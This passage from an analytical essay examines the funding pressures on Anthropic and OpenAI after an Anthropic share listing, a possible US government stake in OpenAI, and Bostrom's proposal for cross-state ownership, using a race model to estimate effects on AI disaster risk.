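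Anthropic can easily pay for the first year, since it had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments before the listing, which brought in about $79 billion more. After that, it needs rapid growth or more investors. If a government offered $50 billion for early access to new models, that would be more than half of what Anthropic received from the listing, the largest initial share sale on record.

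The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who would want to accept such an offer. Public benefit status also protects the directors, since the prospectus warns that Anthropic may delay or abandon profitable opportunities to serve its purpose. Neither protection helps much if employees and suppliers start to worry about the share price. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and a falling price would make it easier for OpenAI to hire them.

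On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Dario Amodei promised that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Courts usually treat such statements as too vague to sue over. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, so competition limits the promise from the start.

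OpenAI has less protection from this pressure because it still has to persuade private investors. EconoTimes reports that in December 2026 the company was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after too few investors were interested in its September target of $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Greg Brockman told a conference in November that he thought OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

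### Shares for Washington or for everyone

OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake, which would be worth $62.5 billion at the valuation OpenAI was seeking in December. The government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel, having taken about 10% in August 2025.

The stake would not tempt a sensible government to let OpenAI arm an enemy. In the earlier two-state example, the home state loses 30 if its rival gets the technology. With 5% of the proceeds, it would break even only if the rival paid 600. Foreign governments would also find it harder to believe that a company partly owned by the US government was neutral, so OpenAI would struggle to run an auction or serve both sides.

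But the stake would make it more profitable for OpenAI to invoke rivalry with China. A safety law that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the government more than $6 billion on paper, and officials would have that loss in mind when the company told them the law would help China. They would also have a financial reason to buy from OpenAI instead of Anthropic. Non-voting shares would create the same incentives.

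In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI development to private companies under their home state's laws and letting rival states buy limited stakes in them. This could ease the rivalry, because a state that owns part of the winning company has less to fear from losing.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives an idea of how much this might help. With two teams that know nothing about each other's capability, maximum enmity and $\mu = 0.5$, the risk of disaster was 75%. Suppose each team owned a fifth of the other. The winner would keep 0.8 of the prize and the loser would get 0.2, so winning would be worth only 0.6 more than losing. A team would then stop cutting safety at

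$$s = \frac{0.8}{2} \times \frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.33$$

and the risk would fall to about 67%. That is a real improvement, but a modest one.

Dividends would do even less to stop an auction. Suppose each of the two states owns 20% of the seller. If one refuses to pay, the seller supplies its rival for about 10. The state that refused loses 30 and gets back 2 as a shareholder, a net loss of 28. It will therefore still accept a net loss of up to 28 to avoid that outcome, compared with 30 if it owned nothing.

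Votes would matter more than dividends. Two rival states with 20% each would hold 40% of the votes in an ordinary company. Both would want to stop its managers from playing them off against each other, and they would need the support of only a few other shareholders. At Anthropic they would be outvoted, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so Bostrom's model would require founders to give up the kind of control that Anthropic's founders insist on. American officials would also have to let China acquire a large voting stake in a company whose models they consider vital to national security, and nothing in their conduct in 2026 suggests that they would.

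China would also have reason to hesitate, because Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. If China expected the United States to freeze its shares in a crisis, owning them would do little to reduce its fear of an American lead.
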